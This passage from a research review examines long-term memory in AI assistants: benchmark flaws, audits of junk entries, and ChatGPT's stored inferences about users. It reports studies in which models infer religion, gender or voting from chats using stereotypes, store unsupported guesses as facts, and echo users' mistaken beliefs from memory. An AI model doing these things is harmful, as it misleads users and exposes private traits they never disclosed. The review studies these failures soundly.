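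The choice of which systems to compare against can also make a result look better. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports an F1 of 69.5 and compares it with what it calls the strongest earlier score, Mem0's 57.3, although MemOS had already scored 79.7. The same paper also includes an example of storing too little rather than too much. The system AtomMem had the highest accuracy in the paper's comparison but missed most of the useful memories.

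### Why question-answering tests can miss a store full of junk

Many comparisons of memory systems don't inspect what the systems store. In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, a system processes a long history and then answers questions about it. Suppose the store holds "User is vegetarian" and 500 useless notes. When a question asks what the user doesn't eat, the system retrieves the note about diet along with 19 useless ones, and the model ignores the 19 and answers correctly. The useless notes don't lower the score, but failing to store the note about diet would have. On these tests, it is usually safer to store too much than too little.

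*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared ways of extracting memories and found that less selective extraction better preserved the context needed to answer questions. It recommends against aggressive filtering. That advice makes sense for the paper's tests, but they don't measure whether a user would want all that context kept.

Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, measured what question-answering scores leave out by loading the same small set of notes into 13 systems and checking which notes each one retrieved. Mem0 found 99 per cent of the notes it needed, but its retrieval precision was 0.06. When asked what a login service depended on, it returned one of the two right notes and 17 others. A model could often still answer correctly from such a list, so a question-answering score would hide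 the problem.

Flynt's figures don't measure the decision to store, because Flynt chose the notes. They also depend heavily on how many notes a system returns. If a system returns 18 notes and the question needs only one, its precision can't exceed 0.06, however well it ranks them. Flynt's own system was the only one to score 1.00 on both measures.

Junk does more harm when the system can retrieve only a few entries. Mem0's *memory eviction and forgetting in ai agents* explains that recall gets worse as a store grows, because each additional fact is another candidate for a place in the search results. *MemAudit* (2026) tests whether a model can reconstruct facts about a user from the store. In that test, a system called memt wrote a median of 458 long entries per user, the most of any system, and came last of four when each could retrieve only five entries. The systems also differ in other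 ways, so the size of the store may not fully explain the result.

Unanswerable questions are better at exposing false memories. Ha and colleagues found that retrieving more entries raised MemGuard's average accuracy on LoCoMo but made it worse at recognising unanswerable questions. They also examined cases in which a model answered such a question anyway, and traced 97.7 per cent of them to the step that writes memories. This figure is probably too high, because their method first looks for any stored entry that could plausibly have prompted the answer, even a loosely related one, and attributes the error to retrieval only if it finds none. Still, the result is a good reason to include these questions, and Ha and colleagues could find no published scores on them for most of the systems they compared.

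The tests themselves also have flaws. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 errors in the answer key for 1,540 questions, including some invented facts. If the judge marked strictly against this key, a perfect system would score about 93.6 per cent, which is close to Mem0's reported 92.5. However, the judge is lenient, and accepted up to 63 per cent of answers that penfieldlabs had deliberately made wrong. The audit also points out that each LongMemEval-S history fits in a modern model's context window, so a model could pass that test without a memory store.

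A correct answer may not come from the stored memories. *MemForest* (2026) checked whether the text each system gave its model contained the evidence for the answer. The evidence was missing for 29 to 37 per cent of correct answers from Mem0 and two other systems, and for 5 to 12 per cent of those from the remaining systems. In these cases, the model may have guessed, or the judge may have been too generous.

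### One user's audit of Mem0

Few people have published counts of what a memory system stored in everyday use. A developer who posts as jamebobob (2026) ran Mem0 on a personal AI agent for 32 days, from 23 February to 26 March 2026, and then checked every entry. According to *mem0-vigil-recall*, 97.8 per cent of the 10,134 entries were junk. That leaves about 220 good entries, or about seven of the more than 300 that Mem0 wrote each day. The developer described the details in issue 4573 of Mem0's GitHub repository and then stopped using Mem0.

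A filter can produce a result like this even if it catches most of what is worth storing. Suppose one remark in 200 is worth storing, and the system keeps 90 per cent of those but also 20 per cent of everything else. Its precision would be 2.2 per cent, the same as in the audit.

The audit covers one person's agent, and an agent that carries out tasks may generate much more routine text than casual conversation does. A very small model, gemma2:2b, did the extraction for the first 20 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model, did it for the last 12, so the overall figure doesn't show how well a good model would do on its own. The developer also maintained 12 patches to Mem0. Mem0 was redesigned the following month, so the audit doesn't describe the current version.

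The developer also decided what counted as junk. Other people disputed parts of the analysis in the GitHub discussion, and the developer makes "no claim of being right". But the developer was also the user the memories were about, and so was better placed than an outside researcher to judge which ones were useful.

The audit is evidence that a store can fill almost entirely with junk in practice, but it can't show how often this happens to other users. The ChatGPT data from Dash and colleagues cover many more people, but they used GPT-4o to check whether the conversation supported each entry, and a well-supported entry can still be junk.

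### Who decides what should have been stored?

Precision and recall figures depend on someone's judgement of what was worth storing. The HaluMem researchers made that judgement by generating the reference memories before the conversations. If the model then added a useful detail that wasn't in them while writing the dialogue, a system that stored it would get no credit for recall.

Chen and colleagues had eight reviewers check more than half of the sessions in the medium set. The reviewers judged that the conversation supported 95.7 per cent of the items, and they also rated each item's relevance and whether its category was right. These ratings do not show whether an item was worth remembering, or whether the references had missed something that was. Other researchers nevertheless treat the references as the ideal store. *Route to Remember* (2026), for instance, gives them to a model as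 an "oracle" to compare real memory systems against.

*MemAudit* instead evaluates a store by whether a model can use it to reconstruct the user's hidden profile. This avoids labeling individual remarks, but it rewards a store for revealing as much as possible about the user. An assistant could therefore do well while remembering things the user would rather it forgot.

Another approach is to judge memories by whether they later help. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measures a memory's usefulness separately for each task, without letting the model that writes the memories tailor them to that task. But a memory such as the shade of paint in the user's hall may be useless for one task and essential for another.

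It is also difficult to work out how much a single memory contributed to a score. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none of them could determine the value of any individual memory. A simple model shows one reason. Suppose the score on a question is

*b* + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ,

where *b* is how well the model does without memories, and each *v* is the value of one of the *k* memories that the system retrieves. If the system always retrieves ten memories, adding 1 to the value of every memory and subtracting 10 from *b* leaves every score unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether a particular memory helped, did nothing or did harm. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the system retrieves, for example by asking the same question with and without the memory.

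Researchers can apply most of the five tests by reading the transcript or by waiting to see what happens later. But only the user can say whether they expected the assistant to store a fact, so researchers can't use HaluMem for that test, because none of its 20 users is a real person.

A reasonable way to measure precision would be to have real users read their stored entries and mark the ones they don't want. Measuring recall would take much more work, because users would also have to read the remarks the system rejected. In the example of 200 remarks, the system rejected about 180, only one of which was worth keeping, and a user would have to read them all to be sure of finding it.

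## Facts the user stated and facts the system inferred

Dash and colleagues studied real users, unlike HaluMem, which uses fictional ones. For each of ChatGPT's 2,050 memory entries, they checked how closely it followed from what the user had typed. Some entries repeat the user's words, some have almost no support in what the user typed, and others fall in between.

### Five levels of support

| Level | What the user typed | Memory entry |
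|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "I play the cello in a quartet" | "User plays the cello in a quartet" |
| Paraphrase | "I don't eat meat or fish" | "User is vegetarian" |
| Deduction | "My twins start school in September" | "User has at least two children" |
| Guess from one cue | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana" |
| No support | "My sister can't eat gluten" | "User cannot eat gluten" |

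Quotations and paraphrases are stated facts. A deduction adds something the user didn't say but could hardly deny. A guess adds something that may well be true, although other explanations also fit. Further cues can strengthen a guess. For example, "User likes Nirvana" is close to a deduction if the user has asked for guitar tabs to three Nirvana songs and the date of a tribute concert.

The scale measures whether the system had grounds for an entry, not whether the entry is true. The system can guess correctly, or it can quote the user accurately and still store something false because the user was joking.

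In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe inference as a second step after extraction. In their example, a user who wants help with a sick-leave note mentions waking up with a fever again. The system first extracts that fact, then infers that the user may have an ongoing health problem. They use "memory" only for the extracted facts. Real memory stores don't separate the two as clearly, and an inferred entry such as "User likes Nirvana" looks just like one the user dictated.

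### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to get copies of their chat histories, which they donated to the study. ChatGPT had written memory entries for 65 of the participants, and the researchers could detect no user request for 96 per cent of those entries.

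GPT-4o sorted the entries by content. It found personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names, in 28 per cent, special-category data, most often about health, in 7 per cent, and descriptions of a mental state, such as a wish or a fear, in 52 per cent. The first two figures are fairly rough, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 entries, compared with 93 per cent for mental states.

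GPT-4o also rated how well the conversation supported each entry, on a scale much like the one above.

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The "logically inferred" category includes conclusions that don't strictly follow from what the user said. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT stored that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". That is a reasonable inference, though he might only have wanted meal ideas. GPT-4o rated "User likes Nirvana" as weakly supported.

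Most entries therefore had good support. But the 65 participants had about 32 entries each on average, and if 9 per cent of entries are weakly supported or worse, a user with 32 has about three of them, along with four or five that ChatGPT inferred. If the weakly supported entries were spread at random, about 95 per cent of users with 32 entries would have at least one. They may instead cluster, for example among people who upload a lot of documents.

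The ratings could be too low where GPT-4o couldn't see an uploaded file. They could also be too high, because GPT-4o could have repeated its own misreadings. Dash and colleagues say it was the model the participants had originally been talking to. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries, ten at each rating, and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7 per cent of the time, which makes widespread misreading unlikely.

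### What "84 per cent grounded" measures

Dash and colleagues give a more favourable figure in their abstract, where they report that 84 per cent of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This comes from a count of shared words. For an entry *m* and a comparison text *T*, the measure is

overlap = (words of *m* that also appear in *T*) / (words in *m*).

An average of 84 per cent means that most of an entry's words also occur somewhere in the comparison text. It doesn't mean that 84 per cent of entries are correct, or even that someone judged them well supported. The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison text.

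| Comparison text | Average overlap | Average rating by GPT-4o (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | 47% | 3.40 |
| The user's messages so far in the conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memory entries from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus memory entries from earlier conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

The user's own words account for 63 per cent. The other 21 points come from adding entries that ChatGPT had already written.

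Part of that increase is trivial, because many entries begin with "User", a word people rarely use for themselves. The entry "User is vegetarian" shares one word in three with the message "I'm vegetarian". If the store already contains "User is in Singapore", the overlap rises to three in three because "User" and "is" now match too, although the user's location has nothing to do with their diet.

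A false entry's word overlap can rise in the same way. "User cannot eat gluten" shares two of its four words, "eat" and "gluten", with "My sister can't eat gluten". If an older entry reads "User cannot drive", it supplies the other two words, and the overlap reaches 100 per cent.

More seriously, a bad entry can count as support for the next one. For example, ChatGPT might store "User likes Nirvana" and later write "User likes Nirvana and other grunge bands". The old guess supplies much of the new entry's wording, so the new entry looks well grounded even if the user was making a playlist for somebody else. Each step also adds a chance of error. If each inference has an 80 per cent chance of being right when the one before it was right, all three inferences in a chain are right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

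GPT-4o's ratings share this weakness, because the researchers told it to consider past memories as well as the user's messages when they gave it both. The breakdown of 77, 14, 5 and 4 per cent comes from the setting that included all past memories. The effect seems modest, since the average rating was 4.11 with the messages alone and 4.25 with all the memories added. But the 77 per cent would probably be somewhat lower if only the user's own words counted.

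All of these entries come from ChatGPT's older list. Yildirim (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* that they predate the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, so the percentages may not carry over. Background synthesis is designed to draw conclusions across conversations, which gives it more opportunities to infer. ChatGPT already made some inferences when it used the older list. Zaman and Hoque report in their larger audit that it turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses.

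### How accurately models guess

Researchers have also asked models to guess personal details directly, usually to show what a snooper could learn. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The best model's first answer was right about 85 per cent of the time. One person had complained about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 placed them in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

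More recent experiments found similar accuracy. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran Staab and colleagues' method with GPT-4o, which guessed correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on a set of fictional users. Their own method, which links each guess to particular posts, scored 86.7 per cent. It scored 84.6 per cent on 208 real Reddit users, but they tested only age and sex. Their marking was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and a place counted if it was right at a coarser level. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one might do better.

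*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is more relevant to memory than research on Reddit comments because it examines private chats. Zaman and Garimella collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users had explicitly described themselves. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always choosing the most common answer. For most users whose country or gender it got right, it needed only the first 5 per cent of the history.

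The model was less accurate for some groups than the averages suggest. It correctly identified 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that technical topics suggest a man, technical skill suggests a Westerner, fluent English suggests an American, and contemporary interests suggest someone young. Under these assumptions, a woman in Lagos who asks for help with Linux could be mistaken for a man and a Westerner.

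A confident answer can also add less information than it seems to. The model was right 79 per cent of the time when it answered "male", but 66 per cent of the participants were men, so its guess was only moderately better than calling everyone male. "Female" was much more informative because it was right 76 per cent of the time, although only 34 per cent of the participants were women.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the model also guessed more private details from their ChatGPT histories. Its F1 was 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for monthly income and 0.52 for how they had voted in 2024. A model can write a plausible sentence about someone's voting preference even when its guesses are this unreliable, and the wording of the stored sentence won't show how weak the guess was.

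### The case for storing inferences

The argument for storing inferences runs roughly as follows.

1. People rarely announce their preferences.
2. A model can work out many of those preferences from what people ask for and how they react.
3. The right guesses improve later answers by more than the wrong ones spoil them.
4. The assistant has to store the guesses to get this benefit.

People rarely announce their preferences. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for adapting an assistant's writing style, starts from the observation that people usually reveal style preferences through interaction. *MemAudit* similarly assumes that long-term facts emerge through constraints, corrections and repeated behaviour while the user is busy with something else. Someone who likes short answers, for example, is more likely to keep asking for shorter replies than to state the preference at the start of a chat. However,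 this is a better argument for inferring preferences about tone and format than for inferring religion or health, which people may have left unsaid on purpose.

The evidence that models can work out preferences is mixed. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), human testers and a small Google model both did well at identifying preferences that a conversation only implied, though this was an easy test using dialogues the researchers had written to contain such preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences by talking to a simulated user, but their success varied a lot between tasks. The least encouraging results come from *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), in which GPT-5 and its smaller variants scored only 40 to 55 per cent on implied preferences. Accuracy fell when a preference went against a stereotype and when the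 model had to work out whose preference it was. Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but Zaman and Garimella found the same weakness with stereotypes in a different model with real users, so it is unlikely to be specific to one test.

The most direct evidence on whether right guesses outweigh wrong ones comes from Monteiro and colleagues, who built a tool that drew inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories. They asked 18 users to rate 215 of these inferences, and the users rated 77.2 per cent as accurate. Under the earlier formula for when a note is worth storing, a 77 per cent chance of being right is enough as long as the harm from a wrong note is less than about 3.4 times the benefit of a right one. A guess about music easily meets that condition, but a guess about an illness might not.

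But participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know. One person accepted an inference about how she planned things but asked, "Why it would want to know that." The other 143 accurate inferences made up about two-thirds of all the inferences. These weren't a random sample, since participants picked half of them because they stood out and the tool picked the other half because they seemed sensitive. The tool also only approximates what a commercial assistant would infer.

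The claim that the assistant has to store its guesses is the weakest part of the argument. It could instead store "User asked for bands like Nirvana" and decide what that implies if music comes up again. Storing a guess is more useful when the evidence is spread thinly over a year of chats, because the assistant can't reread them all each time it answers. So the argument is stronger for patterns supported by a lot of evidence than for guesses from one cue, which the assistant could make again just as easily later.

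### The case against

The opposing argument concerns what happens to a guess once the system writes it down.

1. An inference is uncertain when the system makes it.
2. A short memory entry usually omits the uncertainty.
3. A model that reads the entry later treats it as settled.
4. By then, the evidence that would expose a mistake is out of reach.

The attribute experiments show the uncertainty, and the best evidence that memory systems drop it comes from Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026). In one test, Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions that a colleague, Alice, has administrator access to a computer system. Alice later loses that access, but nobody mentions it. In all four conversations, Mem0 and LangMem both turned the early remark into a confident statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator. An AI agent that used these memories to decide on access then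 approved 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem, although Alice should have had permission only to view. When the conversation included the correction, both libraries updated the memory and the agent approved none of the requests.

The share of faulty memories explained by a lost hedge or source varies with the kind of text. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) found that it was 55 per cent for conversational hearsay but only 7 per cent for business email. Chats with an assistant contain both kinds of language, so the share there could fall between these figures or outside them.

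Kwon's experiments also concern doubts that a person expressed and the system dropped. When a model makes its own guess, the user may not have expressed any doubt for it to drop. The user who wanted bands like Nirvana, for example, didn't say "I might like Nirvana". ChatGPT inferred that the user liked the band and recorded it as a fact from the start.

Models often act more cautiously if a memory still contains a doubt. In another of Kwon's tests, agents that read "Alice's clearance is admin" wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests. When the memory said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, two Claude models granted none, while three other models granted between 24 and 40 per cent. "Reportedly" had much less effect, and most of the models acted as though it weren't there.

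Whether users can find the evidence behind a remembered fact depends on the product. The chat log usually still contains the original message, but a user who sees only "User likes Nirvana" has no easy way to find that message among thousands of others.

The case against storing inferences is strong when the entry is a flat statement with no link to its source, as ChatGPT's saved memories were. It is much weaker when the entry records the uncertainty and the evidence behind the inference. The inference also has to be one the user would tolerate. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were mostly comfortable with the inferences, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74.

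### Remedies compared

The remedies differ in what they would do with the request for bands like Nirvana.

| Remedy | What happens to the guess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the quotation and date | "User likes Nirvana. Source: 'Give me bands like Nirvana', 3 March" | The quotation may not support the claim |
| Mark the confidence | "User may like Nirvana (inferred from one request)" | Later rewriting can remove the mark |
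| Ask the user | The system stores it only after a yes | Questions interrupt the user |
| Infer only when needed | "User asked for bands like Nirvana" | The system must guess again each time |
| Reword the query | The user sends something less personal | This request has nothing personal to remove |

The quotation and date are the core of provenance, the record of what an entry is based on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, recommends also recording how the system transformed the evidence, how confident it was, and every later change to the entry. It also recommends storing raw observations, extracted facts and inferences separately. Existing systems often fall short of these recommendations. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival system, reports that Supermemory keeps the source passage, Memobase deletes its sources, and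 Mem0 loses them when it updates an entry. The description of Mem0 applies to its older design.

Quoting the message behind an inferred fact makes some mistakes obvious. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail of the job as a fact about the participant. Another found that the tool had treated a single request as a habit, and wanted to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." Participants used the linked messages to tell whether the tool had misread something or made it up.

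But a link to a source doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. Khan and colleagues' method cited specific posts for nearly all its guesses. When GPT-4o checked the posts cited for correct guesses about real Reddit users, it found that they supported the guess only 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for random posts. Human annotators found support more often, at 85 per cent for the cited posts and 33 per cent for random ones.

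Automatic checks against the source also miss many unsupported memories so far. In one set of memories that Kwon labelled for *FACTWASH*, 27 of the 29 bad entries contained something the system had invented or inferred. A detector that had to quote the closest source text before ruling an entry unsupported caught 8 of the 27 and raised 6 false alarms. For now, provenance probably helps a person reviewing a memory more than it helps software reject one.

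A model compressing notes is more likely to keep a mark of confidence if the mark has its own labelled field. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, once with the doubt in brackets and once with separate fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. A model then compressed eight notes at a time into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3 per cent of cases with the fields and 14.4 per cent with the brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 per cent. Making the bracketed text longer did not help.

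Even with the better format, the model often failed to keep the doubt, though in many of those cases it had dropped the whole claim, which does less harm than keeping the claim without the doubt. The compression was also far more severe than most memory systems need. With less compression, the strongest model kept the doubt every time in both formats.

Even if a mark survives, it may not affect the model that reads it. In one of Kwon's earlier tests, an agent approved expenses using an outdated budget. Labelling the budget as unverified reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong decisions from 67 to 6 per cent, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 66 per cent. With a similar label on a correct memory about access rights, Claude Haiku 4.5 needlessly referred 74 per cent of its decisions to someone else.

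A system can decide in advance where uncertain entries may go, rather than rely on the reader's judgement. Tenure, Flynt's memory system, labels each entry as stated, inferred or exploratory, and leaves exploratory ones out of the short profile that accompanies every request. This should stop a passing interest from affecting unrelated answers, but inferred preferences still enter the profile. Flynt's tests measured retrieval, so they don't show how often the labels are right.

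Asking the user is the only remedy that can settle whether a guess is true, and it need not burden the user much. In Dash and colleagues' data, 23 per cent of entries fell below the level of paraphrase, or about seven per user. If the system could identify those entries, checking them would take about seven questions over a whole chat history. Background synthesis might produce many more such entries.

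Some questions would be unwelcome even if the assistant asked them politely. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study saw an inference that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Someone who came for help with a spreadsheet may not want to be asked whether they are lonely. For guesses like that, it seems better to store nothing than to ask the user to confirm them.

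The assistant can also store only what happened, such as the request for bands like Nirvana, and infer something from it only when a question calls for it. A wrong guess then affects only one answer and can't become evidence for another entry. The assistant can also use anything it has learned since the request. In Kwon's comparison, a store that kept each remark verbatim never turned a tentative claim into a confident one, while Mem0 and LangMem always did.

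Waiting to make an inference until the model is composing an answer also has drawbacks. The system has to find the right remark when it needs it, and it may miss a pattern that shows only across hundreds of messages. Users also can't correct the inference, because it never appears on a list they can review. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a single cue, but for a long-running pattern it is probably better to store the inference with its evidence attached.

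### Attribution Shield

Dash and colleagues propose changing what the user sends. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts the memory that ChatGPT might write from a query, warns the user if that memory would contain sensitive information, and suggests a more general wording. For example, it rewords "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers built versions with three open models, using examples from five users. They either trained the model further on those examples or put ten of them in its prompt. For the main test, they took about 36 queries that had led to memories and asked GPT-4o whether the original or the rewritten query attributed less to the user. It chose the rewritten query 94.4 per cent of the time for the trained version and every time for the prompted one. The researchers judged that the rewritten queries still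 got a useful answer in 87 per cent of cases for the trained version and 91 per cent for the prompted one.

These are good results for a small test, but they show only that the new wording is less personal. ChatGPT could still infer from a question about quitting cannabis that the user wants to quit, and store that. The rewrite would then have replaced a stated fact with a guess from one cue, which is just as sensitive and harder to justify storing.

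Rewording also can't remove clues that the user doesn't notice. Zaman and Garimella's model guessed most people's country and gender even after the researchers removed the messages in which users described themselves. And some questions need personal details. Someone asking whether their symptoms suggest diabetes has to describe them, because a general question would get a general answer.

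## What a bad memory does to later answers

An entry in the memory store can spoil an answer if it is false, out of date, or true but irrelevant to the question. Even a true entry on the right subject can spoil an answer if the assistant uses it in a setting where it doesn't apply.

### Four faults in later answers

An assistant might mistakenly store "User cannot eat gluten" after the user makes a remark about their sister. When the user later asks for a simple white loaf, the assistant suggests one made with rice flour. The recipe works, so the user may never find out why it was so complicated. *Reglos* (2026), which describes a personal memory agent, reports that other people's preferences remain hard to handle because the system extracts a sister's or colleague's preference as the user's own.

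In OpenAI's take-out example, the memory "User is in Singapore" was once true but is now out of date, so ChatGPT gets both the city and the time wrong. It tells the user that it is about 5.19 on Sunday morning and recommends McDonald's delivery, probably from the breakfast menu.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an irrelevant memory with a user who often talks about cooking and then asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Comparing encryption to a locked pantry would not be false, but it would make the answer longer and odder for no reason.

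An assistant can use a true memory in the wrong setting. Suppose it has stored "User is vegetarian", and the user asks what to cook for their father, who loves steak. A search for relevant memories would probably select the entry because it concerns food, and the assistant might then suggest a mushroom pie. Revealing a true entry to the wrong person is a similar error, which also raises privacy problems.

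The gluten entry is the only one the system should not have stored. The Singapore entry needed an end date, and the entries about cooking and vegetarianism were worth keeping. A bad answer therefore doesn't prove that the system was wrong to store the entry behind it.

### PersistBench

PersistBench, the set of tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, focuses on entries that cause problems even if they are true. It has 500 tests, each with a memory store and a question. Of these, 200 test for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of life affects an answer about another. For example, a remark about failing exams might turn up in advice about a rash. Another 200 test for memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a stored belief when it should answer objectively. The last 100 require the model to use a stored fact, so it can't do well overall by ignoring its memories.

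To create the tests, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a few memories and a question, then vary them. Three models answered each version, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. A search algorithm then focused on the versions that caused the worst failures. For the leakage and sycophancy tests, the researchers tried the best candidates on three more models. They then added unrelated memories, bringing the final stores to between 4 and 16 entries, and human annotators discarded anything unnatural. Of 875 leakage candidates, 251 passed the automated checks.

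Each of 18 models received the whole memory store with each question. The models answered each leakage and sycophancy question three times and failed if any answer was bad. They answered each question about useful memories once and failed if they missed any of the relevant facts. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
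| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 33.5 | 94.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 38.0 | 98.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 47.0 | 99.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5 | 97.0 | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.5 | 99.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0 | 96.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5 | 96.5 | 20.0 |
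| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 61.5 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.0 | 99.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5 | 99.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |

The median failure rate was 53 per cent for leakage and about 98 per cent for sycophancy. If only one answer per question is counted, the medians fall to 28 and 87 per cent, which is closer to what a user who asked once would see. The judge was somewhat strict about leakage. In a check of 52 answers, it flagged 25 as failures and a human annotator flagged 20, with 17 flagged by both. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

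Two controls show that the stored memories caused most of the failures. When the researchers replaced each question's memories with those from other tests, the sycophancy rate on a sample fell from 59–100 per cent, depending on the model, to 6–42 per cent. Five models given no memories still failed about 30 per cent of the sycophancy tests on average. Some of those failures are ordinary agreeableness, but the judge could still see the memories, so it may also have penalised answers that matched the stored belief by chance.

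These rates don't apply to everyday chats, because the search was designed to find combinations that made models fail. The tests also start with memories already stored, so they can't show how often a real system would save such memories. They also can't show that the system should have rejected them, because a memory that leaks into one answer might improve ten others, which PersistBench doesn't measure.

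The results show that storing even a true fact can make later answers worse, and developers should weigh that harm when deciding whether to keep a note. Stored opinions seem especially harmful. Pulipaka and colleagues say the most effective remedy is to prevent assistants from storing inappropriate memories or reusing them indiscriminately, but they tested only changes made after storage.

### Tests that include extraction

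Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, ran real memory systems on conversations, so their results also reflect what those systems stored. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morality, they generated a short chat in which a user expresses a mistaken view. A model then answered the question with either the full chat or only the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

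| GPT-5.2's context | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Mem0 did the most damage even though it supplied the least text, averaging 1.3 memories per moral question, probably because it kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's objections. In a version of the chats where the assistant objected but the user didn't give way, models using Mem0 memories still switched their answers 42.1 per cent of the time. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 per cent. The tests ran in March 2026, before Mem0's redesign. They used chats built around a misconception, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

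Hu and colleagues studied over-personalisation, which they define as irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetitive answers. They wrote 1,700 questions about 20 people from LoCoMo and scored answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less over-personalisation. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 when it retrieved passages of old conversation, and 46.3 with Mem0. Across the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent.

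Part of that fall was inevitable, because a model with no stored facts about the user can't bring up irrelevant ones. The scores for resisting false statements are more informative. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81.0 without memory to 44.4 with Mem0.

A whole profile can also belong to the wrong person. *HEART-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict a character's decisions. In one experiment, 16 models answered 176 questions using another character's memories and averaged 23.5 per cent accuracy, which was below chance. Every model did better with the right character's memories, even when those memories came from an unrelated situation.

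### How a wrong entry can confirm itself

A wrong entry can also create evidence that seems to support it. Suppose the store contains the false entry "User cannot eat gluten", and the user asks for biscuits. The assistant suggests a gluten-free recipe, and the user bakes it without comment. Months later, the chats contain eight gluten-free recipes and no complaints, so background synthesis infers that the user follows a gluten-free diet. But the assistant suggested those recipes only because of the original entry.

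A user's silence is weak evidence that a remembered entry is right. Let *s* be the chance that a user says nothing when the entry is right, and *t* the chance that they say nothing when it is wrong. Each silence should multiply the odds that the entry is right by *s*/*t*. If *s* is 0.95 and *t* is 0.8, because people rarely correct an assistant, five silences raise the probability from 50 to 70 per cent. A system that wrongly sets *t* at 0.4, as if people objected more often, would reach 99 per cent. Even 70 per cent is probably too high, because the silences probably aren't independent. Someone who missed the error once is likely to miss it again.

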